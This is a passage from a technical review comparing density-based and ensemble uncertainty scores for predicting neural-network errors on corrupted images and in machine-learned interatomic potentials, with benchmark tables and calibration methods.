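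They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on copies of the test images, each corrupted in one of 15 ways, such as noise, motion blur or fog, at one of five levels of severity. For each kind of corruption, they pooled the predictions on clean images with those at all five levels and measured how well each score separated wrong predictions from right ones. They then averaged the results over the 15 kinds and five training runs.

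### The relative area under the lift curve

AUROC measures this separation directly. Postels and colleagues added the relative area under the lift curve (rAULC), which gives more weight to errors among the most certain predictions. Let Fᵢ be the accuracy of the i predictions with the lowest uncertainty, out of N, and let A be the accuracy of all N. Then

AULC = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ / A − 1

A random order of predictions gives an AULC of about 0. The rAULC is the AULC divided by that of a perfect order, in which every correct prediction comes before every wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value is worse than random. The division makes it easier to compare networks that differ in accuracy.

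The table shows five ways to order two right (R) and two wrong (W) predictions, with the most certain first.

| Order | F₁, F₂, F₃, F₄ | AUROC | rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
| R R W W | 1, 1, 0.67, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| R W R W | 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| R W W R | 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| W R R W | 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| W W R R | 0, 0, 0.33, 0.5 | 0 | −1 |

In R W R W, the ratios Fᵢ/A are 2, 1, 1.33 and 1. They average 1.33, so the AULC is 0.33, and dividing by the perfect order's 0.58 gives an rAULC of 0.57. R W W R and W R R W have the same AUROC, but only W R R W has a negative rAULC, because its most certain prediction is wrong. The rAULC suits a system that acts on its most certain predictions and passes the rest to a person.

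### Results on corrupted photographs

Besides DDU, the comparison included density scores on features from networks trained with the 2020 reconstruction loss and from networks with contrastive pretraining, which teaches a network to tell individual images apart. The ensemble and MC dropout used mutual information as their score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, rAULC | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, rAULC |
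|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.708 | 0.762 | 0.596 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.623 |
| DDU feature density | 0.673 | 0.441 | 0.635 | 0.339 |
| Density, reconstruction loss | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.726 | 0.514 |
| Density, contrastive pretraining | 0.794 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.558 |
| MC dropout | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.818 | 0.726 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.713 |

DDU's density ranks errors much worse than softmax entropy, which any classifier provides. DDU's networks were about as accurate on clean images as ordinary networks, so accuracy does not explain the gap. Pooling the severity levels should have helped density, because errors become more common as the damage increases, and even a score that measured only the amount of damage would do better than chance.

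Postels and colleagues reimplemented DDU, and their CIFAR-10 version was also poor at detecting unfamiliar images. Its AUROC on house numbers was 0.663, while Mukhoti and colleagues reported 0.979. Some of the weakness in error ranking may therefore come from how Postels and colleagues trained the network or fitted the mixture.

The other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. With contrastive pretraining, density detected house numbers almost perfectly (0.992), but its AUROC for errors on CIFAR-10 was well below that of MC dropout. On CIFAR-100, the reimplemented DDU was better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers (0.809 against 0.741) and CIFAR-10 images (0.764 against 0.756), but far worse at ranking errors.

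### Driving scenes

Postels and colleagues also tested segmentation, where every pixel counts as a separate prediction. They used scenes from the CARLA driving simulator and corrupted copies of street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset. The CARLA networks learned from scenes with the sun overhead. For the test scenes, they lowered the sun in steps until it was 5 degrees below the horizon, and increased the rain in four steps.

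| Score | Cityscapes, AUROC | CARLA, AUROC | CARLA, rAULC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.815 | 0.854 | 0.818 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.813 |
| DDU feature density | 0.731 | 0.467 | −0.038 |
| Density, reconstruction loss | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.619 |
| MC dropout | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.730 |
| Ensemble | 0.835 | 0.863 | 0.812 |

In the simulator, DDU's density was slightly worse than guessing at predicting errors, so correctly labelled pixels tended to get slightly higher uncertainty than wrongly labelled ones. DDU did best on the unaltered photographs of Pascal VOC.

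The ensemble's advantage over softmax entropy was also small in the simulator, and MC dropout did worse than softmax entropy. In the darkest scenes, however, all the networks whose outputs were shown tended to label the sky as a building, and the ordinary softmax was the most confident about this mistake. It was uncertain mainly along the edges of objects. MC dropout and the density score with reconstruction loss indicated more uncertainty about the mistake, so density can help detect large, confident mistakes even when its overall ranking is poor.

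### Why density ranks errors poorly

Stronger regularisation of the features did not reliably help. Postels and colleagues trained digit classifiers with different regularisation strengths and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. The Spearman correlation between regularisation strength and rAULC was 0.96 for the reconstruction loss and 0.61 for SNGP, but −0.43 for DDU and −0.83 for DUQ. If anything, stronger spectral normalisation made DDU's ranking slightly worse.

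This is weak evidence about DDU on photographs, because the digit classifier was a small network with three fully connected hidden layers. Such networks usually lack the residual connections that spectral normalisation needs to prevent feature collapse.

Postels and colleagues' main explanation is that features contain information irrelevant to whether a prediction is right. For example, a network's features may encode the lighting in a photograph of a dog, so unusual lighting raises the density score even when the network still recognises the dog. An ambiguous photograph can also have ordinary features, and therefore a low score, even though the network is likely to be wrong. The explanation fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that much of the Mahalanobis signal lies in directions the classifier hardly uses. It also fits the results for SNGP, which takes its uncertainty from its predicted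 class probabilities and was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy on both photograph datasets.

They also argue that density leaves out uncertainty about the weights. The distribution of features z given the training data D depends on both the inputs x and the weights w:

p(z | D) = ∫ [ ∫ p(z | x, w) p(x | D) dx ] p(w | D) dw

A density score estimates only the inner integral, for one setting of the weights. This could help explain why ensembles and MC dropout do better, but not why DDU does worse than softmax entropy, which also comes from one setting of the weights.

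### Density and softmax entropy together

Mukhoti and colleagues designed DDU to use density to decide whether the softmax is trustworthy, then softmax entropy to find ambiguous inputs. A defender of DDU can argue that density alone was never meant to rank every error, so the 2022 comparison tested only half of the method.

The reply is correct about the design, but combining the scores can help a lot or very little, depending on how it is done. Suppose a test set has these 1,000 images:

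| Images | Number | Wrong predictions | Density score | Softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp and clear | 700 | 7 | Low | Low |
| Sharp but ambiguous | 100 | 40 | Low | High |
| Blurred, confident prediction | 150 | 15 | High | Low |
| Blurred, unsure prediction | 50 | 30 | High | High |

The AUROC for finding errors is 0.66 with density alone and 0.84 with entropy alone. Sorting by density first and using entropy to break ties gives 0.85, while sorting by entropy first and using density to break ties gives 0.90. Density therefore adds useful information, but DDU gains little from it because it sorts by density first, which treats every blurred image as less trustworthy than every sharp one. Sorting by density first works better if the blur is so heavy that more than 40% of the confident predictions on blurred images are wrong.

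Experiments on ImageNet support keeping the two scores separate. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 18 methods on a ResNet-50. The Mahalanobis score did not separate right predictions from wrong ones on clean images, and was uncorrelated with how much human annotators disagreed about the label. Its rank correlation with the ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. But the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the entropy split had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 with each other in every method that provides them, including ensembles. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore suggest pairing a Mahalanobis score with softmax entropy, much as DDU does.

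In the same benchmark, DDU's own density was the worst method for separating clean ImageNet images from mildly corrupted ones, with an AUROC of 0.675. A density score that detects mild corruption this poorly is not much use for deciding when to trust the softmax. The Mahalanobis score was the best, but it was the only one the researchers had tuned on those corruptions, and its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

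When Mucsányi and colleagues increasingly corrupted ImageNet images, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for finding errors stayed almost constant for every method except the Mahalanobis score. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. Method rankings also differed substantially between the two datasets on 9 of 13 tasks, so the exact order in the 2022 results may not apply to larger datasets.

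Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, combine the two kinds of signal instead of checking one before the other. They estimate each class's density from the distance to its nearest training features, without fitting Gaussians. Their atypicality score is the inverse of the predicted class's density at the new input. Their ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the strongest competing class divided by that of the predicted class. They take the logarithm of both scores, rescale each to between 0 and 1, and rank the inputs by a weighted average of the two.

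The score measures how early errors appear when a person checks the inputs from most to least uncertain. A random order scores about 50, and higher is better. The corrupted images and texts have natural kinds of damage, such as noise and typing errors. Half of each attacked set consists of inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

| Data | Score | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
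| CIFAR-10 | Softmax entropy | 77.8 | 70.8 | 50.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ambiguity and atypicality | 78.8 | 72.5 | 55.6 |
| House numbers | Softmax entropy | 88.7 | 87.7 | 50.3 |
| House numbers | Ambiguity and atypicality | 90.9 | 90.0 | 65.8 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Softmax entropy | 86.2 | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | Ambiguity and atypicality | 87.4 | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| News articles | Softmax entropy | 85.1 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
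| News articles | Ambiguity and atypicality | 86.3 | 74.8 | 76.5 |

The combined score beats softmax entropy every time, but usually by only one or two points. The gain is largest on attacked images of house numbers, where softmax entropy does no better than a random order. The comparison changes two things at once, because the combined score also takes its ambiguity score from neighbouring features instead of the softmax.

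Li and colleagues also report scores close to 50 for several existing measures based on density or Mahalanobis distance. These scores understate how well density can work, because the inputs were ordered by how much of the range of scores they covered, not from the highest score to the lowest.

### Density as a measure of evidence

Evidential deep learning is another way to combine density with the class probabilities. The network outputs a positive number αₖ for each class k, which acts like a count of the evidence for that class. The predicted probability of class k is αₖ / Σⱼ αⱼ, and a small total Σⱼ αⱼ means there is little evidence for any class. The αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

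Standard training doesn't make the total reflect how much relevant data the network has seen. In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) proved that a flexible enough network, trained to the optimum, gives every input the same total. That total depends on a setting the engineer chooses, no matter how large the training set is.

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, bring in the data by fitting DDU's class-wise Gaussians after training. They rescale the log density so that the least dense training example gets 0 and the densest gets 1, and set values outside this range to 0 or 1. The result, s, multiplies every logit:

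αₖ = exp(s fₖ)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the highest class probability is 0.67 at s = 1, 0.51 at s = 0.5 and 0.33 at s = 0. The total evidence falls from 11.1 to 5.4 and then to 3. Scaling by s affects the probabilities in the same way as dividing the logits by a temperature of 1/s, which differs for each input. Every input less dense than the least dense training example gets s = 0, so the method cannot rank these inputs. A single outlier in the training set can also move the cutoff.

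On clean CIFAR-10 images, the area under the precision-recall curve for separating right predictions from wrong ones was 0.991 for Yoon and Kim's method, 0.979 for standard evidential learning and 0.972 for dropout. This measure treats correct predictions as the positive cases, so it rises with accuracy even if the ranking does not improve. Their network was 91.1% accurate, against 83.6% and 82.8% for the other two. Density can't have caused the higher accuracy, because it multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which does not change which class is highest. Yoon and Kim also made other changes to the training. Their experiments on corrupted images measured how well the method detected the corruption, not how well it ranked errors. Compared with using the highest softmax probability, the area under the precision-recall curve rose by 0.14 on handwritten digits but by at most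 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

Carlotti and colleagues give density a more direct meaning. If n training examples have density p(x) near an input, the expected number of examples in a small region around it is proportional to n p(x). They split this number among the classes according to the classifier's probabilities and add a prior count α₀ for each class:

αₖ = α₀ + n p(x) P(k | x)

Suppose there are three classes, each prior count is 1, and the classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.9. The final probability of that class is 0.88 if n p(x) is 100, 0.48 if it is 1, and almost exactly one third if it is 0.01. The classifier's confidence therefore has little effect where there are few training examples.

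For CIFAR-10, the density comes from class-wise Gaussians on 640 features. A density in that many dimensions is not literally a count, since halving every feature would multiply it by about 10¹⁹³. The scale of the density affects how quickly the probabilities move towards the prior, so an engineer has to check that scale on real data.

The table compares the method with others on CIFAR-10. The Brier score is the sum over the classes of the squared difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so lower is better. For house numbers, the target gives all ten classes the same probability.

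| Method | Accuracy | Brier score, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, house numbers | Brier score, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and Kim's method | 88.8% | 0.176 | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.384 |
| MC dropout | 95.3% | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.611 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1% | 0.059 | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.420 |
| Density-informed counts | 95.0% | 0.098 | 0.900 | 0.966 | 0.111 |

The density-informed counts detect unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble and give much less confident predictions on house numbers. The ensemble's probabilities are better on CIFAR-10 itself.

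Carlotti and colleagues also tested their method without the classifier and then without the density. Removing the classifier did not change the AUROCs for unfamiliar images, so the detection comes entirely from density. Removing the density left accuracy the same and improved the Brier score on CIFAR-10 from 0.098 to 0.083. Density therefore made the probabilities on familiar images slightly worse but lowered confidence on unfamiliar ones. None of their test sets contains gradually corrupted images, so the results do not show whether the combined score would rank errors better than softmax entropy.

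Two other methods use density to correct confidence on corrupted data. *Density-Softmax* (2023) reports the lowest calibration error of the methods it compares on misclassified images from corrupted CIFAR-100. Lowering confidence on every image would also reduce that error, but this method stayed confident on ordinary test images. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) studies 3D object detectors. Under corruption, standard corrections fitted after training lost most of their benefit, while versions that also used density gave consistently better calibration. Density also improved the calibration of class probabilities when the training scenes came from Boston and the test scenes from Singapore. These results concern calibration, which can improve even if error ranking does not.

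## Predicting errors in atomistic simulations

An interatomic potential is a function that takes the elements and positions of a group of atoms and returns their energy and the force on each atom. A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny distance, recomputes the forces at the new positions, and repeats. Quantum-mechanical calculations, usually with an approximation called density functional theory (DFT), give accurate forces but are too slow for long simulations of large systems. Chemists therefore train neural networks on a limited number of DFT results and use the networks as potentials.

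Such a network typically computes a feature vector for each atom from the arrangement of its neighbours, converts it to an energy for that atom, and adds up the energies. The force on atom i follows from how the total energy E changes with its position rᵢ:

Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ

A Gaussian mixture fitted to the atoms' feature vectors can give each atom its own uncertainty score, which helps locate a single unfamiliar atom in a large structure. However, the force on an atom depends on the slope of the energy and on the neighbours' energies, and the mixture's density at that atom's features measures neither.

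Interatomic potentials are well suited to testing error ranking because researchers can run DFT on any arrangement of atoms and compute the error in every predicted force. DFT is itself approximate, but its results contain almost no random noise, so Tan and colleagues treat nearly all of the uncertainty as epistemic.

Errors can also accumulate. A simulation of 5 picoseconds in steps of 0.5 femtoseconds needs 10,000 predictions in a row. One inaccurate force prediction can push two atoms too close together, which takes the arrangement further from the network's training data and makes the next prediction worse. A network may also assign a low energy to an impossible arrangement, so that the simulation moves toward it and fails.

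### One molecule at rising temperatures

Zhu and colleagues tested the mixture on 3BPA, a flexible molecule with 27 atoms. They used NequIP, a network design that builds in the symmetries of three-dimensional space, and trained two versions, with 8 and 16 features per atom, on structures at 300 K. They then tested the networks' force predictions at temperatures up to 1200 K. The molecule bends and stretches more as the temperature rises, so the test structures gradually become less like the training structures.

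Zhu and colleagues compared the mixture with ensembles of ten networks. They set one threshold for a large force error and another for high uncertainty, then checked how many of the large errors had high uncertainty and how many of the high-uncertainty predictions had large errors. The mixture detected large errors about as well as the ensembles.

They also used the scores to select new training structures for one round of active learning, with one of the molecule's internal angles fixed. The table shows how much lower the mean force error was after retraining on these structures than after retraining on randomly selected ones.

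| Structures | Mixture | Standard ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed angle | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Another fixed angle | 39.9% | 32.1% |

Both scores selected much more useful structures than random choice. Each score did better on one of the two angles, so these results do not favour either, but the mixture needed only one network.

### Familiar molecules, ammonia and silica glass

Tan and colleagues judged the mixture less favourably in 2023. They used PaiNN, another network design, with 128 features, and compared four ways of estimating uncertainty. These were the mixture, an ensemble, mean-variance estimation (in which the network learns to output a variance along with its prediction) and deep evidential regression (which applies the evidential approach to numerical targets).

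| Dataset | Training structures | Test structures | Result for the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small organic molecules | 1,000 per molecule | 1,000 more from the same simulation | Worst on every measure, but within the error bars |
| Ammonia | 78, with energies of 0–5 kcal/mol | 200, with energies of 0–100 kcal/mol | Close to the ensemble and better than the other two |
| Silica glass | 1,590, with 699 atoms each | 402, with much higher energies and forces | No consistent order |

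The measures were Spearman correlation, AUROC for detecting large errors, and two calibration metrics. Any error above the 20th percentile counted as large, which included four fifths of the test cases. Tan and colleagues report that changing this threshold hardly affected the results.

For the ten organic molecules, the test structures come from the same simulation as the training structures, so errors probably depend more on how hard the forces are to learn, which density does not measure, than on how unfamiliar the structures are. Mean-variance estimation, which learns from the errors themselves, ranked errors well here. On ammonia it did worst of the four methods, because a network can only learn the size of its errors where it has training data.

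The mixture's success on ammonia is surprising given how little data it had. The 78 training molecules contain 312 atoms, while a full covariance matrix for 128 features has 8,256 distinct entries. The test structures may have been easy to recognise as different from the training data, because their energies reached 20 times the training maximum. They also came from earlier trial runs that deliberately distorted molecules to raise a network's uncertainty.

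### Simulation stability and retraining

Tan and colleagues then ran simulations of ammonia with each method's networks, in sets of 100 at temperatures from 300 K to 1000 K. They counted a run as unstable if two atoms came closer than 0.75 ångströms (Å) or moved more than 2.25 Å apart, or if the predicted energy fell below the molecule's true minimum.

For retraining, they searched for new structures by starting from training structures and shifting the atoms to maximise

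p(x) u(x), with p(x) proportional to exp(−E(x) / k_B T)

Here u is the uncertainty, E the predicted energy, T a temperature and k_B Boltzmann's constant. The factor p(x) steers the search away from structures whose energy is so high that a real molecule would almost never reach them. Two rounds of this search added 40 structures for each method, all labelled with DFT.

| Method | Stable runs before retraining | Gain after two rounds |
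|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 50% | about 30–40 points |
| Deep evidential regression | 42% | about 30–40 points |
| Mixture | 33% | 52 points |
| Mean-variance estimation | 25% | about 30–40 points |

The uncertainty scores were not used in the runs before retraining, so the first column compares the accuracy of the forces. The ensemble had an advantage there because it averages the forces from several networks. The gain after retraining is a better measure of the scores. The mixture gained the most and reached 85%, about the same as the ensemble.

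A simulation can be stable and still get the chemistry wrong. An ammonia molecule is a shallow pyramid that can turn inside out, like an umbrella, by crossing an energy barrier. After retraining, only the ensemble predicted that barrier accurately. Most of its new structures had energies below 30 kcal/mol, whereas the mixture's were concentrated between 70 and 90. The real barrier is about 6 kcal/mol, so the mixture's samples may have helped the network avoid badly distorted molecules without improving its predictions along the path the molecule follows as it inverts.

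The silica simulations were much harder to keep stable. Tan and colleagues ran ten simulations at 2500 K for each method, each planned to last 1 nanosecond, or 4 million steps. After one round of retraining, the ensemble's simulations stayed stable for much longer, while the mixture's improved less. After the second round, both methods' simulations became less stable even though their errors on the test set had fallen, so a lower average test error is weak evidence that a potential will stay stable in a long simulation. In that round, the mixture had selected structures with far higher energies and forces than the other methods did.

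### Why the two comparisons disagree

The results of Zhu and colleagues agree with those of Tan and colleagues where their tests are most alike. The mixture ranked errors about as well as an ensemble on both the hot 3BPA structures and the high-energy ammonia molecules, which lie outside the training data. The clearest weakness Tan and colleagues found was on test structures from the same simulation as the training structures, where there is little unfamiliarity for density to detect.

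The comparisons also used the scores for different tasks. Zhu and colleagues used each score to select structures, then measured force errors. Tan and colleagues used the score to generate structures, and if the uncertainty keeps rising as atoms are distorted, this search can lead to arrangements of little practical interest. They also ran simulations with the retrained networks, a test that favours an ensemble because its averaged forces are more accurate.

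The networks differed too, but the number of features is probably not the main reason. Tan and colleagues varied the number of features and clusters on the organic molecules and found that neither affected the mixture's performance. The mixture is a reasonable way to find unfamiliar structures for someone who will use a single network anyway, but if training several networks is practical, the ensemble predicts forces more accurately and also provides an uncertainty estimate.

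### Bayesian networks against ensembles

Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared two variational Bayesian networks with ensembles of five networks. They trained these small networks on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and on QM7, a set of 7,165 small organic molecules. They did not test a mixture, but their results help identify the method a mixture has to match.

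The table shows results for the Bayesian network with an independent Gaussian for each weight. The energy errors are averages in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom, and the correlations are Spearman correlations between the uncertainty and the energy error.

| Data | Error, Bayesian | Error, ensemble | Correlation, Bayesian | Correlation, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all data | 21 | 6 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
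| Titanium dioxide, one fifth of the data | 54 | 35 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| QM7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The ensemble predicted energies more accurately on average in all three rows and ranked errors much better in two of them. The Bayesian network made fewer extreme errors in some tests. For example, with one fifth of the titanium dioxide data, its root-mean-square force error, which gives large errors more weight, was 1.65 eV/Å, compared with 2.64 eV/Å for the ensemble.

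The other Bayesian network, which lets the weights vary together, had the lowest calibration error on titanium dioxide but was the worst at ranking errors, with correlations of 0.13 and 0.19. Its error bars had about the right width overall but were little help in finding the bad predictions.

The Bayesian networks also saved little computing time. On the full titanium dioxide data, training took 1.2 hours for the network with independent weights and 1.3 hours for all five members of the ensemble. Predicting the test set took 0.64 seconds with 20 random samples of the Bayesian weights and 0.03 seconds with the ensemble. On this evidence, an ensemble is the better benchmark for a mixture, although with correlations of 0.30 to 0.45 it still ranks many errors in the wrong order.

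### Steering a simulation with the score

An ordinary simulation spends most of its time near low-energy structures, so training data collected from it contains many near-duplicates. *Enhanced sampling of robust molecular datasets with uncertainty-based collective variables* (Tan, Dietschreit and Gómez-Bombarelli, 2024) uses the mixture score to push the simulation away from these structures. Chemists already steer simulations along a chosen quantity, such as a bond angle, but they have to know in advance which quantity matters. They can steer along the uncertainty score without knowing this.

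The method attaches an imaginary particle at position λ to the score u(x) by a spring and simulates both together with the energy

V(x) + k_B T (u(x) − λ)² / (2σ²) + B(λ)

V is the network's energy for the molecule. B is a bias that changes during the run to help λ move freely over the range of scores. A smaller σ makes the spring stiffer. As λ rises, the spring pulls the molecule towards unfamiliar structures, but the molecule can also return to familiar ones. A further boost to the energy helps the molecule leave energy valleys where it would otherwise get stuck.

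The researchers tested the method on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose shape depends mainly on two backbone angles. The first network's training set had 100 structures, most of them in a single energy valley. In each round, the researchers ran two short steered simulations, kept structures with uncertainty scores above a cutoff, grouped similar ones and took one from each group for retraining. The steered runs reached valleys that unsteered runs of the same length missed. The retrained networks closely reproduced the reference map of stable shapes, with most of the improvement in the first few rounds. The whole experiment used fewer than 7,000 structures, compared with 38,000 in an earlier project on the same molecule.

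After ten rounds, simulations steered by ensemble disagreement had explored much less of the molecule's range of structures than those steered by the mixture score. Ensemble disagreement is nearly flat among structures similar to the training data and rises steeply outside them, so a stiff spring made the simulations break down and a soft one had almost no effect. The mixture score changes more smoothly, so its slope can steer the simulation.

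This is an advantage for exploration and doesn't show that the mixture ranks errors better. The reference map also came from a conventional force field with fixed formulas instead of quantum mechanics. Some shapes remained unexplored even with the mixture, possibly because the program stopped any run in which two atoms came closer than 0.75 Å.

### An extrapolation grade for foundation potentials

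Foundation potentials are networks trained on structures from across much of the periodic table, so that chemists can use them without training their own. Training one can take thousands of hours of GPU time, and an ensemble requires training several. In 2026, Lysogorskiy and colleagues built a feature-distance score into GRACE, a family of such potentials. They call it an extrapolation grade and scale it so that 1 marks the edge of the training data.

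The grade, γ, comes from a Mahalanobis distance instead of a mixture density. For each chemical element, the method groups the training atoms into clusters and computes each cluster's mean and covariance. It assigns a new atom to the cluster with the nearest mean, computes the Mahalanobis distance d to that cluster, and divides it by the cluster's threshold θ:

γ = d / θ, with θ = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

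The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) are computed from the distances of the training atoms in the cluster. The MAD is the typical gap between those distances and their median, and the factor 1.4826 converts it to a standard deviation if the distances are Gaussian. For a median of 11 and a MAD of 1, the threshold is 15.4, so an atom at a distance of 20 has a grade of 1.3. Between 2% and 5% of training atoms have grades above 1. Using measured distances to set the threshold avoids the chi-square cutoff that failed on industrial photographs.

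**Choice of features.** Features from the last hidden layer, the usual choice, worked badly. In GRACE, the 65 features in this layer are all computed from only 17 numbers. The surroundings of an atom with just seven neighbours can vary in 18 independent ways, so different surroundings can produce the same features, a problem called feature collapse. Lysogorskiy and colleagues searched for pairs of atoms, each with 50 neighbours, and found pairs with practically identical features even though the neighbours' positions differed by about 5.9 Å on average.

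They therefore use 7,194 numbers from earlier in the network. The method scales each vector to length 1, then uses a fixed random projection to reduce the 7,194 numbers to 128 while roughly preserving the distances between atoms in feature space. It then adds three features containing the logarithms of the original lengths.

The table gives Spearman correlations between each uncertainty score and the force error for three GRACE networks trained on 30,000 structures. The single-network scores use one of the networks, and the ensemble uses all three. The familiar test set comes from the same source as the training data, and the unfamiliar one from a different collection. Each atom's score is averaged with those of its neighbours, because the force on an atom also depends on its neighbours' surroundings.

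| Score | Familiar source | Unfamiliar source |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, last hidden layer | 0.327 | 0.590 |
| Distance, earlier features without scaling | 0.506 | 0.654 |
| Distance, earlier features with scaling | 0.497 | 0.617 |
| D-optimality, earlier features with scaling | 0.433 | 0.607 |
| Ensemble of three | 0.688 | 0.803 |

D-optimality is an older extrapolation grade. It selects a small set of training atoms that span the feature space as widely as possible, then writes a new atom's features as a combination of theirs. The grade measures how large the coefficients in that combination have to be. For example, if there is only one feature and its most extreme training value is 3, an atom with a value of 6 has a grade of 2.

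The ensemble ranks errors much better than any of the single-network scores. Its lead is even larger without averaging over neighbours, at 0.722 against 0.376 on the familiar source. Among the single-network scores, the unscaled features correlate best with error, but Lysogorskiy and colleagues rejected them because they failed a simpler test. When the atoms of a crystal were pulled far apart, the unscaled features shrank towards zero, which lay inside the broad training distribution, so the grade did not flag the crystal as unfamiliar.

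A full-size foundation potential trained only on the first source gave grades above 1 to 28.9% of atoms from the second. A potential of the same design trained on both sources gave such grades to 3.0%. The first potential's average force error on atoms from the second source was 0.123 eV/Å for grades below 1 and 8.4 eV/Å for grades above 1, though a few extreme structures contributed heavily to the higher figure. The grade's correlation with error was 0.638 on the second source but only 0.285 on the first. Tan and colleagues similarly found that density works better outside the training data than within it.

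The grade helped less when the researchers used it to filter predictions of crystals' formation energies. Excluding every crystal that contained an atom with a grade above 1 removed 20% of them and reduced the average error from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom. Most of these crystals were similar to the training data.

**Guided data collection.** Lysogorskiy and colleagues also used the slope of the grade to push simulations of aluminium towards unfamiliar arrangements. They started with a small potential trained on 50 structures and added 200 more from either guided or ordinary simulations. After each selection, they widened the clusters to include the new structure so the simulation would move on to other arrangements. They used a larger GRACE potential instead of DFT to calculate the reference forces.

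At 1100 K, the force error was 8.7 meV/Å with the guided data and 13.7 meV/Å with the ordinary data. For liquid aluminium, the errors were 18.4 and 37.9 meV/Å, respectively. Below about 700 K, the potential trained on ordinary data was slightly more accurate, because more of its examples came from those conditions. Guided sampling is worthwhile when a potential has to cover a wide range of conditions, but it can waste calculations if the simulations stay near room temperature.

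Computing the grade added about 6% to the running time of the smallest potential tested and less than 1% to that of the deepest. Using the grade's gradient to steer a simulation raised the increase to about 30% for the one- and two-layer potentials. An ensemble of three potentials would triple the running time.

### Turning the score into an error bar

A chemist may want to know that a force is probably accurate to within 0.1 eV/Å, but a negative log density has no such unit. Converting it requires calibration structures with known errors. One method, conformal prediction, multiplies the score u by a constant. For each of N calibration examples, it computes the ratio

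s = error / u

and sorts the ratios. For a bound that should hold 95% of the time, the constant q is the ratio at position 0.95(N + 1), rounded up. With 100 examples this is the 96th smallest ratio. If it equals 0.05 eV/Å, an atom with a score of 4 gets an error bar of 0.2 eV/Å.

The bound holds with at least 95% probability if the new structure comes from the same source as the calibration structures. That probability is an average over all structures, so the bound can fail much more often on unusual ones. The guarantee also no longer applies when a simulation drifts into new arrangements, which is when the bound matters most. In the alanine dipeptide experiment, Tan and colleagues scaled the mixture score this way, using 100 calibration structures.

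Multiplying a score by a constant to get an error bar works better for a standard deviation than for a log density, whose zero point is arbitrary. Suppose two atoms have 16 features each and scores of 2 and 6. The second atom's error bar is then three times as wide as the first's. Multiplying all the features by ten adds 36.8 to both scores, which makes the second error bar only 1.1 times as wide as the first, although the atoms haven't changed. A negative score would also produce a negative error bar.

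In their 2023 comparison, Tan and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting two constants:

error variance = a u + b

They chose a and b to maximise the likelihood of the errors on validation data. The constant b absorbs any shift in the scores. For a single Gaussian, this linear form agrees with the exact result for linear regression, but with several clusters it is an approximation.

Neither conversion changes the order of the scores if the multiplier is positive, so a score that ranks errors badly will still do so after calibration. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) show this in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* for MACE-MP-0, another foundation potential, with prediction rigidity as the score. On lithium chloride, the Spearman correlation between the score and the force error was 0.386 both before and after multiplying by one constant. Using a separate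 constant for each of four groups of similar atoms raised the correlation to 0.420.

Their own method trains a small network to predict the multiplier from each atom's features, which raised the correlation to 0.589. Training used 10% of the lithium chloride structures. In another test, the benefit levelled off after about 25 structures, since each one contains many atoms. The method also worked on catalyst surfaces containing platinum after calibration on surfaces without it, raising the correlation from 0.347 to 0.677.

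Ho and colleagues then used the scores to look for the worst prediction in each stretch of a simulation. With three structures per stretch, the original score identified the worst one 30% of the time, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing, and the calibrated score identified it 70% of the time. Judging from these percentages, there were probably only about ten stretches, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

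A learned multiplier is a second model trained to predict errors, so it can fail on structures unlike its calibration data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues warn that such error predictors need a separate test of their reliability outside their own training data. The extrapolation grade that Lysogorskiy and colleagues use does not estimate the size of the error, and they advise anyone who needs the probability of exceeding a given error to measure it on reference calculations from the intended application. Those calculations could also calibrate an ensemble, whose spread already has the units of force but may be too narrow or too wide.

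## Results on medical data and language models

Medicine has no calculation like DFT for checking a prediction. Predictions are usually checked against an expert's label, and a rare condition may have almost no labelled examples, so a score that needs no such examples is attractive. Studies of liver tissue and brain recordings tested Gaussian scores and got very different results. A study of heart scans tested only the spectrally normalised network.

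### Drug damage in liver tissue

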